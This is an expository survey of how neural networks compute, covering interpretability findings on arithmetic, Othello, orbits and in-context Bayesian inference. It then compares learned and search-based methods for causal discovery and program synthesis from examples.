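Outputs alone don't show how a network computes its answers, so researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They also change some activations and measure the effect on the output. They have found large collections of narrow rules in some networks and a compact general procedure in others.

### Reading activations and changing them

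*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. Researchers record activations at one point in the network for many inputs, then train a simple classifier to predict the information from them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) probed the language model Llama 3 8B on short problems such as "226 – 68 =". They trained a separate classifier for each layer and each position in the prompt to pick the answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 on.

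A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if several descriptions of a situation can be read from the same activations, probing can't show which one the network relies on.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 – 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with the saved one. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the answer depends on that component. *Ablation*, a cruder version, sets a component's activation to zero or to its average.

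With these tools, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of connected components that performs a task by itself. Nikankin and colleagues checked their circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations and measuring the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (whole network − everything averaged).

If the whole network scores 1, the fully averaged network 0.5 and the circuit 0.98, the faithfulness is 0.96. Their circuit's faithfulness also averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

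### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In Llama 3 8B's arithmetic circuit, a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward units in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough for correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of these units for different pairs of numbers and found that many respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. They then wrote a program to check each unit against a list of such patterns. Of the 3,200 most important units for each operation, 91 percent fit at least one pattern.

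A few rules can single out the answer to a subtraction problem without any unit carrying out the subtraction. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 179, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, but only 158 fits all three.

Removing all the units of one type lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall to zero because each problem matches several types. When Nikankin and colleagues removed units of all the types that matched a given problem, accuracy dropped much further. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules had developed gradually, and no other mechanism seemed to precede them.

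The 3,200 units are too few to be a table of answers, because there are 501,501 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 with a nonnegative result, or about 157 per unit. They don't amount to a search either. Every possible answer gets a score, but no unit appears to test a candidate, for example by adding 68 to 158 and checking that the result is 226. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism "somewhere in the middle" between memorizing and a robust algorithm.

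### A board game without a board

In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture lines of the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves.

Linear probes can classify each square of the board from the network's activations as empty, belonging to the player whose turn it is, or belonging to the opponent. When researchers altered the activations so that the probes showed a different board, the predicted moves changed to match it. This suggests that the network uses a tidy algorithm that works out the board and then applies the rules.

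Researchers who later studied how the Othello network works out the board found many local rules. One unit is active if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It sometimes marks a square wrongly, and later layers correct the mistake. The rule doesn't apply to similar positions elsewhere on the board. To pick legal moves, the network uses units that detect particular arrangements of discs. There are 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, and units in three of the middle layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

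Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello networks further on small datasets in which the correct output depended only on the current board. They then checked whether each network gave the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one that started untrained scored 0.708. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. So the network's internal board may only be accurate enough to predict the next move.

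A transformer may have no simple alternative to local rules. A person follows the game by updating the previous board after each move. A transformer passes information only from lower layers to higher ones, so if it completes the board at layer six, it can't use that board at layer three when it processes the next move. It has to work out the whole board from the list of moves within a fixed number of layers, just as transformers that simulate automata have to compress many steps into a few.

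### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed.

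The correct law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact law.

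This tests the network's behavior after further training, not its internals, and the failure has other possible explanations. One is that an orbit contains almost no information about the planet's own mass, because heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path. Even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), while the network received positions rounded to bins about 0.014 units wide. It could hardly have worked out a force that depends on the planet's mass. But this doesn't explain why several of the laws don't include distance.

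Rounding also meant that the network had to learn which bins are close together in space, because each of the 7,000 bins per coordinate starts with a random code. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had not fully learned this ordering. The best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in the codes as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could not compute accurate distances.

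Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors did not build up. Transformers with a long input then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the input contained only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's account. Both methods predict orbits well. A network can also continue a circular orbit from a few recent positions without computing a force, as it can with the sine waves described earlier. A network without a force law may therefore have learned a different general procedure rather than a bag of heuristics.

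### Four predictors in one network

Gibson and colleagues found compact procedures in their two-layer transformers, which read sequences from random processes with ten states. They compared each network with four Bayesian predictors. Two of the predictors, one memorizing and one generalizing, use how often each state occurs, and the other two use how often each state follows another.

Ignoring the correction for the prior, a generalizing predictor that counts single states in the sequence A B A B A C A estimates the probability of B at 2/7. One that counts pairs estimates it at 2/3, because B followed A two times out of three. During training, networks went through stages that closely matched the individual predictors. In both single-state stages, the first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence, and the stages differed in how the feed-forward layers used the result. In both pair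 stages, the first layer focused on the previous state. The second layer then picked out the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the generalizing stage, and averaged over all the pairs in the memorizing stage.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal carried by one connection at a time with an average and measuring the change in the output. In the memorizing circuit, the averaged pairs form a summary of the sequence, which they call a task vector. When they inserted the task vector from a sequence generated by one process into the network while it read a sequence from another, the network's predictions followed the first process.

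One attention layer could score many stored processes at once by averaging over the pairs in the sequence. The log-likelihood of a process is the sum, over all pairs, of the log probability it gives to each step, and dividing by the number of pairs turns this sum into an average. Probes support this reading, since the task vectors encoded the posterior over the stored processes rather than the pair counts.

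The memorizing circuit for counting pairs looks more like a search over hypotheses than the general one does, because it weighs a list of candidates by how well they fit. The general circuit finds matches in the input and has no such list.

### Exact posteriors from small transformers

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses tasks with a known posterior and too many hypotheses to memorize. In one, the hidden hypothesis is a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) such matchings, and the network trained on only 100,000. After seeing some of the pairs, it has to predict the partner of a new input. All unused outputs are equally likely, so after 17 pairs each of the remaining three has probability 1/3.

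A six-layer transformer came within about 0.0008 of the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a second task, the network tracked a process with five hidden states whose transition probabilities changed with every sequence, and the divergence was about 0.0001. Networks of similar size without attention or memory did far worse.

These tasks are easier than you would expect from the number of hypotheses. A program can solve the matching task by crossing off the outputs already used, so it tracks 20 items and never considers a whole matching. For the hidden states, 20 observations allow 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible histories, but the standard algorithm updates five probabilities after each observation instead of listing the histories. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to problems like these, where the posterior can be updated one observation at a time, and exclude the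 general problem of choosing between models. They also describe their result as being about inputs and outputs. When they analyzed the network's internals, they found, among other patterns, that activations lie along a low-dimensional surface ordered by the posterior's uncertainty. This is consistent with the network tracking its uncertainty, but it doesn't show what steps the network's algorithm follows.

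Matching predictions may not identify the posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown slopes and one observation, an outcome of 1 when both features are 1. Under one prior, the posterior is a single hump centered on slopes of 0.5 and 0.5. Under another prior, the posterior has the same average but a very different shape. The two posteriors predict the same average outcome for any new input, so comparing average predictions can't distinguish them.

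Aswadi and colleagues let the network continue the data many times, estimate the hidden quantity from each completed sequence, and treat the spread of estimates as the network's posterior. For a network trained on biased coins, the result was close to the correct posterior. For a regression network trained on eight tasks, it matched the memorizing posterior on familiar data, but on new tasks it matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network or the method caused the mismatch on new tasks.

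### Gradient descent inside the layers

Regression networks raise the same question about their internal steps. Johannes von Oswald and co-workers argued in 2023 that transformers learn from the examples in their input by gradient descent, and Aswadi and colleagues list this among the proposed explanations of in-context learning. The arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Starting from a slope of zero, one step of size η gives a slope of η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

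η Σ (x xᵢ) yᵢ.

This is a sum of the earlier outcomes, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, which is essentially what an attention layer computes. Later layers could take additional steps.

A rival account is that the layers carry out a *second-order* method, which also uses the curvature of the error and converges faster. For the earlier dataset whose exact slope is 10/6, gradient descent adds a tenth of 10 − 6w to its estimate w at each step. A second-order method can instead improve an estimate m of 1/6 by replacing it with m(2 − 6m), and use 10m as the slope. If both start from a slope of 1, the estimates are:

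| Estimate | Gradient descent | Second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| Third | 1.560 | 1.624 |
| Fourth | 1.624 | 1.666 |

Both methods approach 1.667, so researchers can't tell them apart from a deep network's final output and would have to read the running estimate after each layer. Either method would be a kind of optimization at run time, but it would improve a single estimate without comparing alternatives. Its only criterion would be how well the slope fits the data and the prior.

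### Why the results differ by task

The results in the table don't quite fit the idea that networks learn algorithms for small problems with an exact formula and heuristics for open-ended ones.

| Task | Exact procedure | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in a language model | Calculate digit by digit | Many narrow rules |
| Othello | Update the board, then check each line | A readable board, built by local rules |
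| Orbits, positions in bins | Fit an ellipse or apply Newton's laws | Accurate predictions, no consistent force law |
| Random processes | Count what followed the current state | A matching circuit, or one that identifies stored processes |
| Matching 20 symbols | Cross off used outputs | Nearly exact posteriors |

Arithmetic and Othello also have short exact rules, but applying them takes many sequential steps. In 999 + 1, for example, a carry passes through every digit. By contrast, finding matches in the input or crossing off used symbols takes only a few parallel steps, so it fits easily into a few layers.

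The form of the input also matters. Llama 3 8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, so it has no direct access to the digits needed for column arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read single digits might work differently. The orbit network's bins similarly hid the distances needed for Newton's law.

The share of training devoted to the task also differs. Other researchers have found mathematical algorithms for modular addition and binary arithmetic in small networks that train on nothing else. Arithmetic is a tiny part of the varied text a language model trains on. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings from small networks extend to large general-purpose models.

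In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess is far more open-ended than any task in the table. The network's activations in some sense encode the best moves several steps ahead, and in certain positions its output depends heavily on this information. A search of this kind would compare moves, which makes this the nearest example here to goal-directed search. But a network could encode good future moves by recognizing a familiar sequence, without comparing alternatives.

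### A range, not two kinds

A bag of heuristics can be exact if it covers every case. In the subtraction example, 34 rules for ranges of 30 numbers, ten for the last digit and three for the remainder after division by 3 would together identify every result from 0 to 999. Covering results up to 999,999 in the same way would take 33,347 rules instead of 47, while column subtraction would need no new ones. The heuristics and column subtraction differ in how many inputs each rule covers and whether the procedure extends to larger numbers.

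The rule for legal moves in Othello can also be written in two equivalent ways, as a complete list of the 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal or as a shorter program that loops over squares and directions. A transformer can't loop over squares within a layer in the same way, so it may need separate units for each part of the board. Implementing the program in a transformer may therefore take as many weights as storing the list.

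Gibson and colleagues found that one type of circuit can fall at either end of this range. In a simplified network, the circuit with a task vector memorized when there were few training processes. The same circuit approached the general solution, without matching earlier states, when there were many processes and the task vector was large enough.

### What inspection can miss

A circuit found in a small network may not exist in a large one. Gibson and colleagues studied two-layer networks on problems with ten states. Their matching circuit resembles one found in large language models. Researchers have also proposed that large models use task vectors, but according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody has yet found a circuit in a large model that implements them.

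Failure to find a search is weak evidence that there isn't one, because researchers can only probe for candidates they have thought to describe. Jenner and colleagues could look for future moves because chess has an obvious set of candidates. In a network that infers causal graphs, the candidates might be whole graphs, single arrows or some combination that people have no name for. Nikankin and colleagues warn of this bias in their own work. They defined the types of heuristic by hand, and 9 percent of the important units fit none of them.

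Researchers can also miss a computation because of the inputs they choose. Nikankin and colleagues traced their circuit only on problems that the model answered correctly, and their faithfulness score is an average. A second mechanism used only on a few hard inputs could leave that average almost unchanged. The look-ahead in Leela's network was crucial only in certain positions, so a sample of easy positions might have shown only pattern recognition.

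## Networks that infer causal graphs from data

Causal discovery is a natural place to look for learned search, because most classical methods explicitly examine candidate graphs. Several trained networks now match or beat those methods on simulated data, although their design includes no step for comparing graphs.

### From a table to a graph

These networks take a table with one row per observation and one column per variable. A row might list the activity of 30 genes in one cell. The networks output a posterior over graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A directly changes B. Some rows may come from *interventions*, in which an experimenter sets a variable directly. If gene A drives gene B, switching off A changes B, but switching off B does not change A.

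Without interventions, different causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. If A and B are correlated, the arrow between them could point either way. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence between variables form a *Markov equivalence class*, and observations cannot identify which graph in the class is correct without assumptions about mechanisms and noise. Enough interventions on single variables remove the ambiguity.

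A graph's score is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the table. Here the second factor is a *marginal likelihood*, an average over every mechanism that the arrows might stand for. Exact inference therefore needs this average for each graph, as well as the sum over graphs. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* that errors in the average over mechanisms can lead to the wrong graph.

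### Methods that search explicitly

Score-based methods rank candidate graphs. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, is L − (k/2) ln n, where L is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting mechanisms, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, each extra parameter lowers the score by 3.45. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, adding an arrow between two variables raises L by 5.0 if their correlation is 0.1, which improves the score, but by only 3.2 if it is 0.08, which does not. The gain is the same whichever way the arrow points, so this score cannot determine the direction of a single arrow. GES, a widely used method, adds arrows greedily while the score improves and then removes those that no longer help. GIES extends it to data from interventions.

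Other methods avoid scoring whole graphs. The PC algorithm tests which variables become independent once others are known. If A and B are independent but each is correlated with C, the arrows probably run from A and B into C. LiNGAM uses asymmetries that appear when mechanisms are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. DCDI and ENCO use gradients to optimize numbers that encode the arrows. DiBS, a Bayesian method, adjusts a set of graphs and their mechanisms together until they represent the posterior, and it has to start again to produce more samples.

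### Training on simulated causes

Real tables with known causal graphs are scarce, so these systems train on simulated ones. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, introduced a system called CSIvA and simulated each of its training datasets in three steps:

1. Put the variables in a fixed order, choose random arrows that all point the same way along it, then shuffle the variables' positions. The graph cannot contain a loop.
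2. Give every variable a random mechanism, such as a weighted sum of its causes, a small random neural network or a table of probabilities.
3. Generate 1,500 rows, most of them with an intervention on one randomly chosen variable.

Ke and colleagues used 15,000 such datasets for graphs of up to 20 variables and 40,000 for larger ones. Their transformer alternates between layers that compare the variables within a row and layers that compare the values of one variable across rows. A second, smaller transformer then outputs the graph one yes-or-no entry at a time, with one entry for each ordered pair of variables, and each entry can depend on the earlier ones. A graph of 80 variables takes 6,400 entries. The design allows loops, but none of the outputs contained one in tests with up to 20 variables and 128 graphs per setting.

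In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) built AVICI, which predicts all the arrows at once by outputting one probability for each ordered pair of variables. Its eight layers alternate in the same way. The training graphs had 2 to 50 variables and the tables had 200 rows. Training took 300,000 steps with at least 48 datasets each, so the network trained on over 14 million datasets, counting repeats. They trained separate networks for linear mechanisms, smooth nonlinear mechanisms and simulated gene activity.

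They also standardized every column to mean 0 and variance 1, which removes a shortcut. A network trained on raw data could learn to point arrows toward the column with more variance. For example, if B is twice A plus independent noise, and both A and the noise have variance 1, then B has variance 5. The rule works in many simulations but fails when the units change.

### Independent arrows and the full posterior

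AVICI discourages loops with a penalty equal to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of arrow probabilities. This eigenvalue is zero only if the arrows cannot form a loop. For two variables with probabilities p and q for the two directions, the penalty is √(pq), which can favor overconfident answers. If the data don't determine the direction, the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which give a penalty of 0.5, whereas probabilities of 1 and 0 give no penalty.

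Dhir and colleagues tested this case with two correlated variables, linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise. A correct posterior puts half its weight on each direction. They drew 500 graphs from each system for each of 100 datasets:

| Graph | Correct | AVICI | CSIvA | BCNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First causes second | 50% | 26% | 49% | 50% |
| Second causes first | 50% | 23% | 51% | 49% |
| No arrow | 0% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
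| Arrows both ways | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

AVICI's figures match those for two independent arrows with probabilities of about 45 and 42 percent. Its estimate for each arrow is roughly right, but its output cannot represent the fact that exactly one of them is present. This error comes from the form of the output, so it would remain even if the hidden layers computed the posterior perfectly.

BCNP, the system of Dhir and colleagues, outputs an ordering of the variables and a set of arrows that all point forward along it, so every sample is free of loops. The network assigns a number to each variable, and an optimization step finds the ordering that scores highest on those numbers, with random noise added so that samples differ. Without the noise, the best ordering is just the variables sorted by their numbers. An optimization over the 2.4 × 10^18 possible orderings of 20 variables can therefore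 reduce to a sort, which never compares complete orderings.

### Accuracy and running time

A system that predicts no arrows makes few mistakes on a sparse graph, so accuracy is easy to overstate. Ke and colleagues report each method's number of wrong entries beside that of an empty graph. With 80 variables, 80 arrows on average and linear mechanisms, CSIvA made 19.6 errors, compared with 49.3 for DCDI, 97.2 for ENCO and 80 for the empty graph. The scores were closer on discrete data generated by random neural networks, where CSIvA made 52.3 errors, DCDI 75.3 and ENCO 61.5. CSIvA was also tested on data from three standard networks with 8, 11 and 20 variables, which the training simulator had not been designed to imitate. It made 3, 5 and 10 errors, while ENCO, the strongest competitor overall, made 5, 9 and 14.

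Lorch and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found. If a system predicts 40 arrows, 30 of them real, in a graph with 60 arrows, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5 and the F1 score is 0.6. On 30-variable tables with nonlinear mechanisms, drawn from the training distribution and including interventions, AVICI scored 0.927 and the best classical method, DCDI, scored 0.555. On linear data with interventions, AVICI scored 0.948 and GIES 0.942. GIES was clearly better on another measure, the number of variable pairs for which the predicted graph would give the wrong effect of an intervention, with 16.5 against AVICI's 72.4. So a search with the right scoring rule can equal or beat the network. AVICI's large advantage on nonlinear data may come mostly from having learned the right rule from the simulator.

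AVICI's lead narrowed on larger graphs. One test used 100 variables, twice as many as in training, and unfamiliar types of graph and noise. On linear data with interventions, AVICI scored 0.601 and GIES 0.639, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On nonlinear data AVICI stayed well ahead, scoring 0.550 against 0.257 for the best competitor.

AVICI runs in a few seconds on ordinary processors. The classical methods ran on four to eight processors for up to 24 hours, depending on the method, and DCDI needed a graphics processor to finish within a day. Training each AVICI network took about four days on eight graphics processors, or 32 processor-days. If DCDI took a full day per dataset, amortization would save computation after 32 datasets, and it would take more datasets to save computation against a faster method.

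Dhir and colleagues used harder conditions, with 20 variables, about 60 arrows and no interventions. They measured the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen real arrow above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing scores 0.5. On data from random neural networks, BCNP scored 0.85, AVICI 0.79, DiBS 0.64 and CSIvA 0.50. CSIvA did better in Ke and colleagues' own tests, but those graphs were sparser and came with interventions, and limited memory forced Dhir and colleagues to use a narrower version of the network. CSIvA's answer can also depend on the order of the columns, which would not affect an exact procedure. AVICI and BCNP are designed to treat the columns symmetrically.

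### A mechanism missing from training

All of these networks learn from a simulator built on assumptions about how causes act. Those assumptions can matter a lot, as a two-variable example shows. Suppose a coin toss sets A to −1 or 1, and B equals A plus noise, which a second toss sets to −0.5 or 0.5. B is then equally likely to be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5.

Someone who knows that the mechanism is linear with independent noise can infer the direction. The best line for predicting A from B has a slope of 0.8. Its error is −0.2 when B is 1.5 and 0.6 when B is 0.5, so the errors depend on B, which rules out a linear mechanism from B to A with independent noise. But if thresholds are possible, B could be the cause, with B taking one of the four values at random and A being 1 whenever B is positive. Both accounts give every possible row a probability of 1/4. The correct posterior therefore depends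 on the training distribution, and a network trained only on linear mechanisms should answer that A causes B, while one trained only on thresholds should answer that B causes A.

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) studied this dependence experimentally in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*. They trained each CSIvA network on 15,000 two-variable datasets, each with 1,500 observations and no interventions, and tested it on 1,500 new datasets. When training and test data had the same type of mechanism and noise, most of the networks made almost no errors and did about as well as specialized algorithms. But CSIvA could not generalize to types of mechanism or noise distribution that were absent from its training data. Montagna and colleagues conclude that learning from examples only moves the restrictive assumptions of causal discovery into the choice of training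 data, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that it might remove the need for them.

The transfer between AVICI's linear and nonlinear networks is a similar test on 30 variables. The table gives F1 scores without interventions, on test data that also had unfamiliar graphs and noise:

| Test data | AVICI trained on linear | AVICI trained on nonlinear | GES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.672 | 0.191 | 0.548 |
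| Nonlinear | 0.273 | 0.618 | 0.285 |

GES is an explicit search with a scoring rule for linear mechanisms, and on nonlinear data it did about as badly as the network trained on linear data. We could not tell from those results alone which of the two was searching. Failure on a new mechanism therefore shows that a system's knowledge is specific to one family of mechanisms, but that knowledge may be in the scoring rule of a search, in a formula or in a collection of heuristics.

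The failure on new noise is more informative. For linear mechanisms, DirectLiNGAM, one of the specialized algorithms Montagna and colleagues used, works for any non-Gaussian noise because it looks for the direction in which the errors are independent of the cause. A network that had learned this short procedure would have coped with noise it had not seen. Training evidently produced a narrower solution. This is reasonable, since the best predictor for one kind of noise uses its exact shape, and the training loss does not reward handling other kinds.

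Lorch and colleagues, by contrast, describe their networks as robust. When AVICI was trained with Gaussian noise and tested with very different noise and new types of graph, its F1 score on linear data without interventions fell from 0.828 to 0.672, and GES's fell from 0.643 to 0.548. Graph size is one likely reason for the difference. With two variables and no interventions, the direction can be inferred only from the details of the mechanism and noise. In graphs of 30 variables, patterns of independence determine the direction of many arrows, and these patterns remain when the noise changes.

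### Mixing mechanisms

Montagna and colleagues found that training on several types of mechanism and noise together significantly improved generalization. Dhir and colleagues found that mixing did little harm. One BCNP network trained on all their types of mechanism and graph scored 0.86, 0.83 and 0.77 on the three types of mechanism, compared with 0.85, 0.85 and 0.72 for networks trained on each type separately. The mixed network also did well on simulated gene data that matched none of its training types, scoring 0.84, while DiBS scored 0.81 and AVICI, trained on the same mixture, 0.66.

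Training on a mixture of mechanisms widens the family that the network covers, as a broader prior would for a search over hypotheses. But it doesn't necessarily make the network's computation more general, because the network could learn to recognize the type of mechanism from the shape of the data and then apply a specialized method for that type. Tests on mechanisms inside the mixture can't distinguish this from a more general computation.

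Mixing mechanisms in the training data does not always help either. In the example with A and B, either mechanism alone would determine the causal direction. But if half the training datasets came from the linear mechanism and half from the threshold mechanism, the correct posterior would be 0.5 for each direction, no matter how many rows the table had. A network trained on the mixture should therefore be less certain, even though it would score worse on a test that counts errors.

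### Building a graph arrow by arrow

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build a graph through an explicit series of decisions. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) introduced one such system, DAG-GFlowNet, in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. It starts from an empty graph, and at each step it either adds one arrow or stops. It blocks any arrow that would close a loop. A neural network supplies the probability of each choice.

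Training aims to make the probability of stopping at a graph proportional to its reward R(G), which is the prior probability of the graph times its marginal likelihood. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), which extends the approach to the mechanisms, gives the condition that every pair of neighboring graphs must satisfy:

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′).

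Here G′ is G with one more arrow. P(G′ | G) is the probability of adding that arrow, and P_B is a fixed rule for stepping backward, such as removing an arrow at random. Without this rule, a graph with three arrows would come up too often, because it can be built in six different orders.

For two variables, suppose the empty graph has a reward of 1 and each one-arrow graph has a reward of 4. The posterior probabilities are then 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. From the empty graph, the network should stop with probability 1/9 and add each arrow with probability 4/9. After adding one arrow it must stop, because adding the other would create a cycle. Either arrow satisfies the condition, since 4 × 1 × 1/9 = 1 × 4/9 × 1. The condition depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so the normalizing constant cancels, as it does in Monte Carlo sampling.

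*Generative Flow Networks* calls the method an ideal fit for this problem because a graph is made up of separate arrows. The method also makes part of the computation easy to inspect. The candidates at each step are the possible next arrows, every partial graph is visible, and an explicit rule scores the graphs during training. Researchers don't need probes to find out whether the system compares candidates, because its designers built the comparison in.

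DAG-GFlowNet differs from CSIvA and AVICI in two important ways. It needs a marginal likelihood that it can compute, whereas they need only a simulator. Its rewards also depend on the dataset, so it amortizes graph sampling for only one dataset and must be retrained for each new one. Like DAG-GFlowNet, CSIvA builds its graph sequentially, but it fills in the adjacency matrix in a fixed order and does not score the partial graph.

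Across the two approaches, the learned part can range from the whole inference to a guide for a hand-written procedure. If compression or variety pushed every inference network toward search, we would expect to find search inside the one-pass systems too. GFlowNets don't bear on that question, because people chose their search procedure.

### Newer systems

Later networks infer more than the graph. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) passes AVICI's graph to a second network, which infers the mechanisms and can then simulate interventions. This network remained competitive with methods that used the same inferred graphs but were fit separately to each dataset. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) directly predicts the effects of interventions when the graph is uncertain.

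Other systems are designed for breadth. *TabCausal* (2026) pretrains a network across many causal environments. It cites two other systems from 2026: *Arrow*, described in its title as a foundation model for causal discovery, and *CauScale*, designed for larger graphs. Broader pretraining makes the mixing question more important, because test families may rarely be clearly new to a model trained on many kinds of mechanism.

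### What accuracy can tell us about search

Some kinds of search would take more computation than AVICI performs. On a table of 30 variables and 1,000 rows, it does very roughly 250 billion multiplications, judging by the number of its weights and the size of its attention layers. Even if the order of the variables were known, there would be 2^435, or about 10^131, possible graphs, so the network can't score them all. Searching over sets of direct causes, as Eaton and Murphy's exact method does, would mean considering 16 billion sets, which leaves about 16 multiplications for each, too few to fit a mechanism. But if no variable has more than three causes, there are only 122,700 sets, which leaves about two million multiplications for each. AVICI therefore does enough computation for a limited search over small sets of causes, or for a direct procedure based on comparing pairs of variables.

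The effect of depth is weak evidence of internal search. Lorch and colleagues trained versions of the nonlinear network with one, two, four and eight layers, which scored 0.635, 0.825, 0.937 and 0.972 on a measure of arrow prediction where 1 is perfect. An iterative procedure that refines its answer layer by layer would improve like this, but so would a network that gains more capacity for heuristics.

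A better test would use graphs on which simple rules fail, as Saparov and colleagues did for path-finding. Suppose two fair coin tosses cause a third variable, which is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Each cause alone is uncorrelated with the effect, so a network that looks for correlated pairs will miss both. Searching the 406 possible pairs of causes in a 30-variable table would find them, and interventions could confirm the direction. Three such causes would mean checking 3,654 sets, and four would mean 23,751. A network trained on such graphs that succeeded on new ones would have to combine variables in some way that gives the same result as checking sets. Its accuracy still wouldn't show whether it scores the sets one by one or uses a shortcut, such as solving equations.

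## Networks that infer programs from examples

*Program synthesis* from examples means finding a program that turns each of a few inputs into the matching output, usually so that it can be applied to a new input. This is inference with programs as the hypotheses, and the number of possible programs is unlimited, whereas ten variables allow a fixed number of causal graphs. Researchers have tried both hand-written searches and networks that answer directly.

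### How fast the space grows

Suppose a tiny language has three operations on whole numbers: add 1, double and square. A program is a sequence of one to three operations, so there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 programs. If the first example has input 2 and output 9, three programs fit it: "add 1, square", "double, double, add 1" and "square, double, add 1". If the prior divides a program's weight by 3 for each step, their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A second example, with input 3 and output 16, leaves only the first program, because the other two give 13 and 19.

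Each extra step multiplies the number of programs by the number of operations. With 30 operations there are 5.9 × 10^14 ten-step programs, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 19 years to try them all. Eleven steps would take about 560 years. This exhaustive search is the enumerating program from the description-length bound, so its code is short, but it is far too slow.

### Learned guidance for a hand-written search

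A network can shorten the search by estimating which programs are likely. Ordinary code then searches, using that estimate as a prior. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, count two early systems, DeepCoder (2016) and RobustFill (2017), among those that work this way. If a network correctly ruled out 20 of the 30 operations, 10 billion ten-step programs would remain, and the same computer could test them in under three hours.

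Changing the language can also shorten the search. The title of DreamCoder (2021) describes its method as "wake-sleep library learning". Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, explain that library learning automatically adds new functions to a language, and that wake-sleep methods train an inference network on samples from a generative model, as in amortized inference. Suppose five new functions each replace a common pair of steps. A ten-step program built from those pairs becomes a five-step program in a language of 35 functions, which has only 52.5 million five-step programs.

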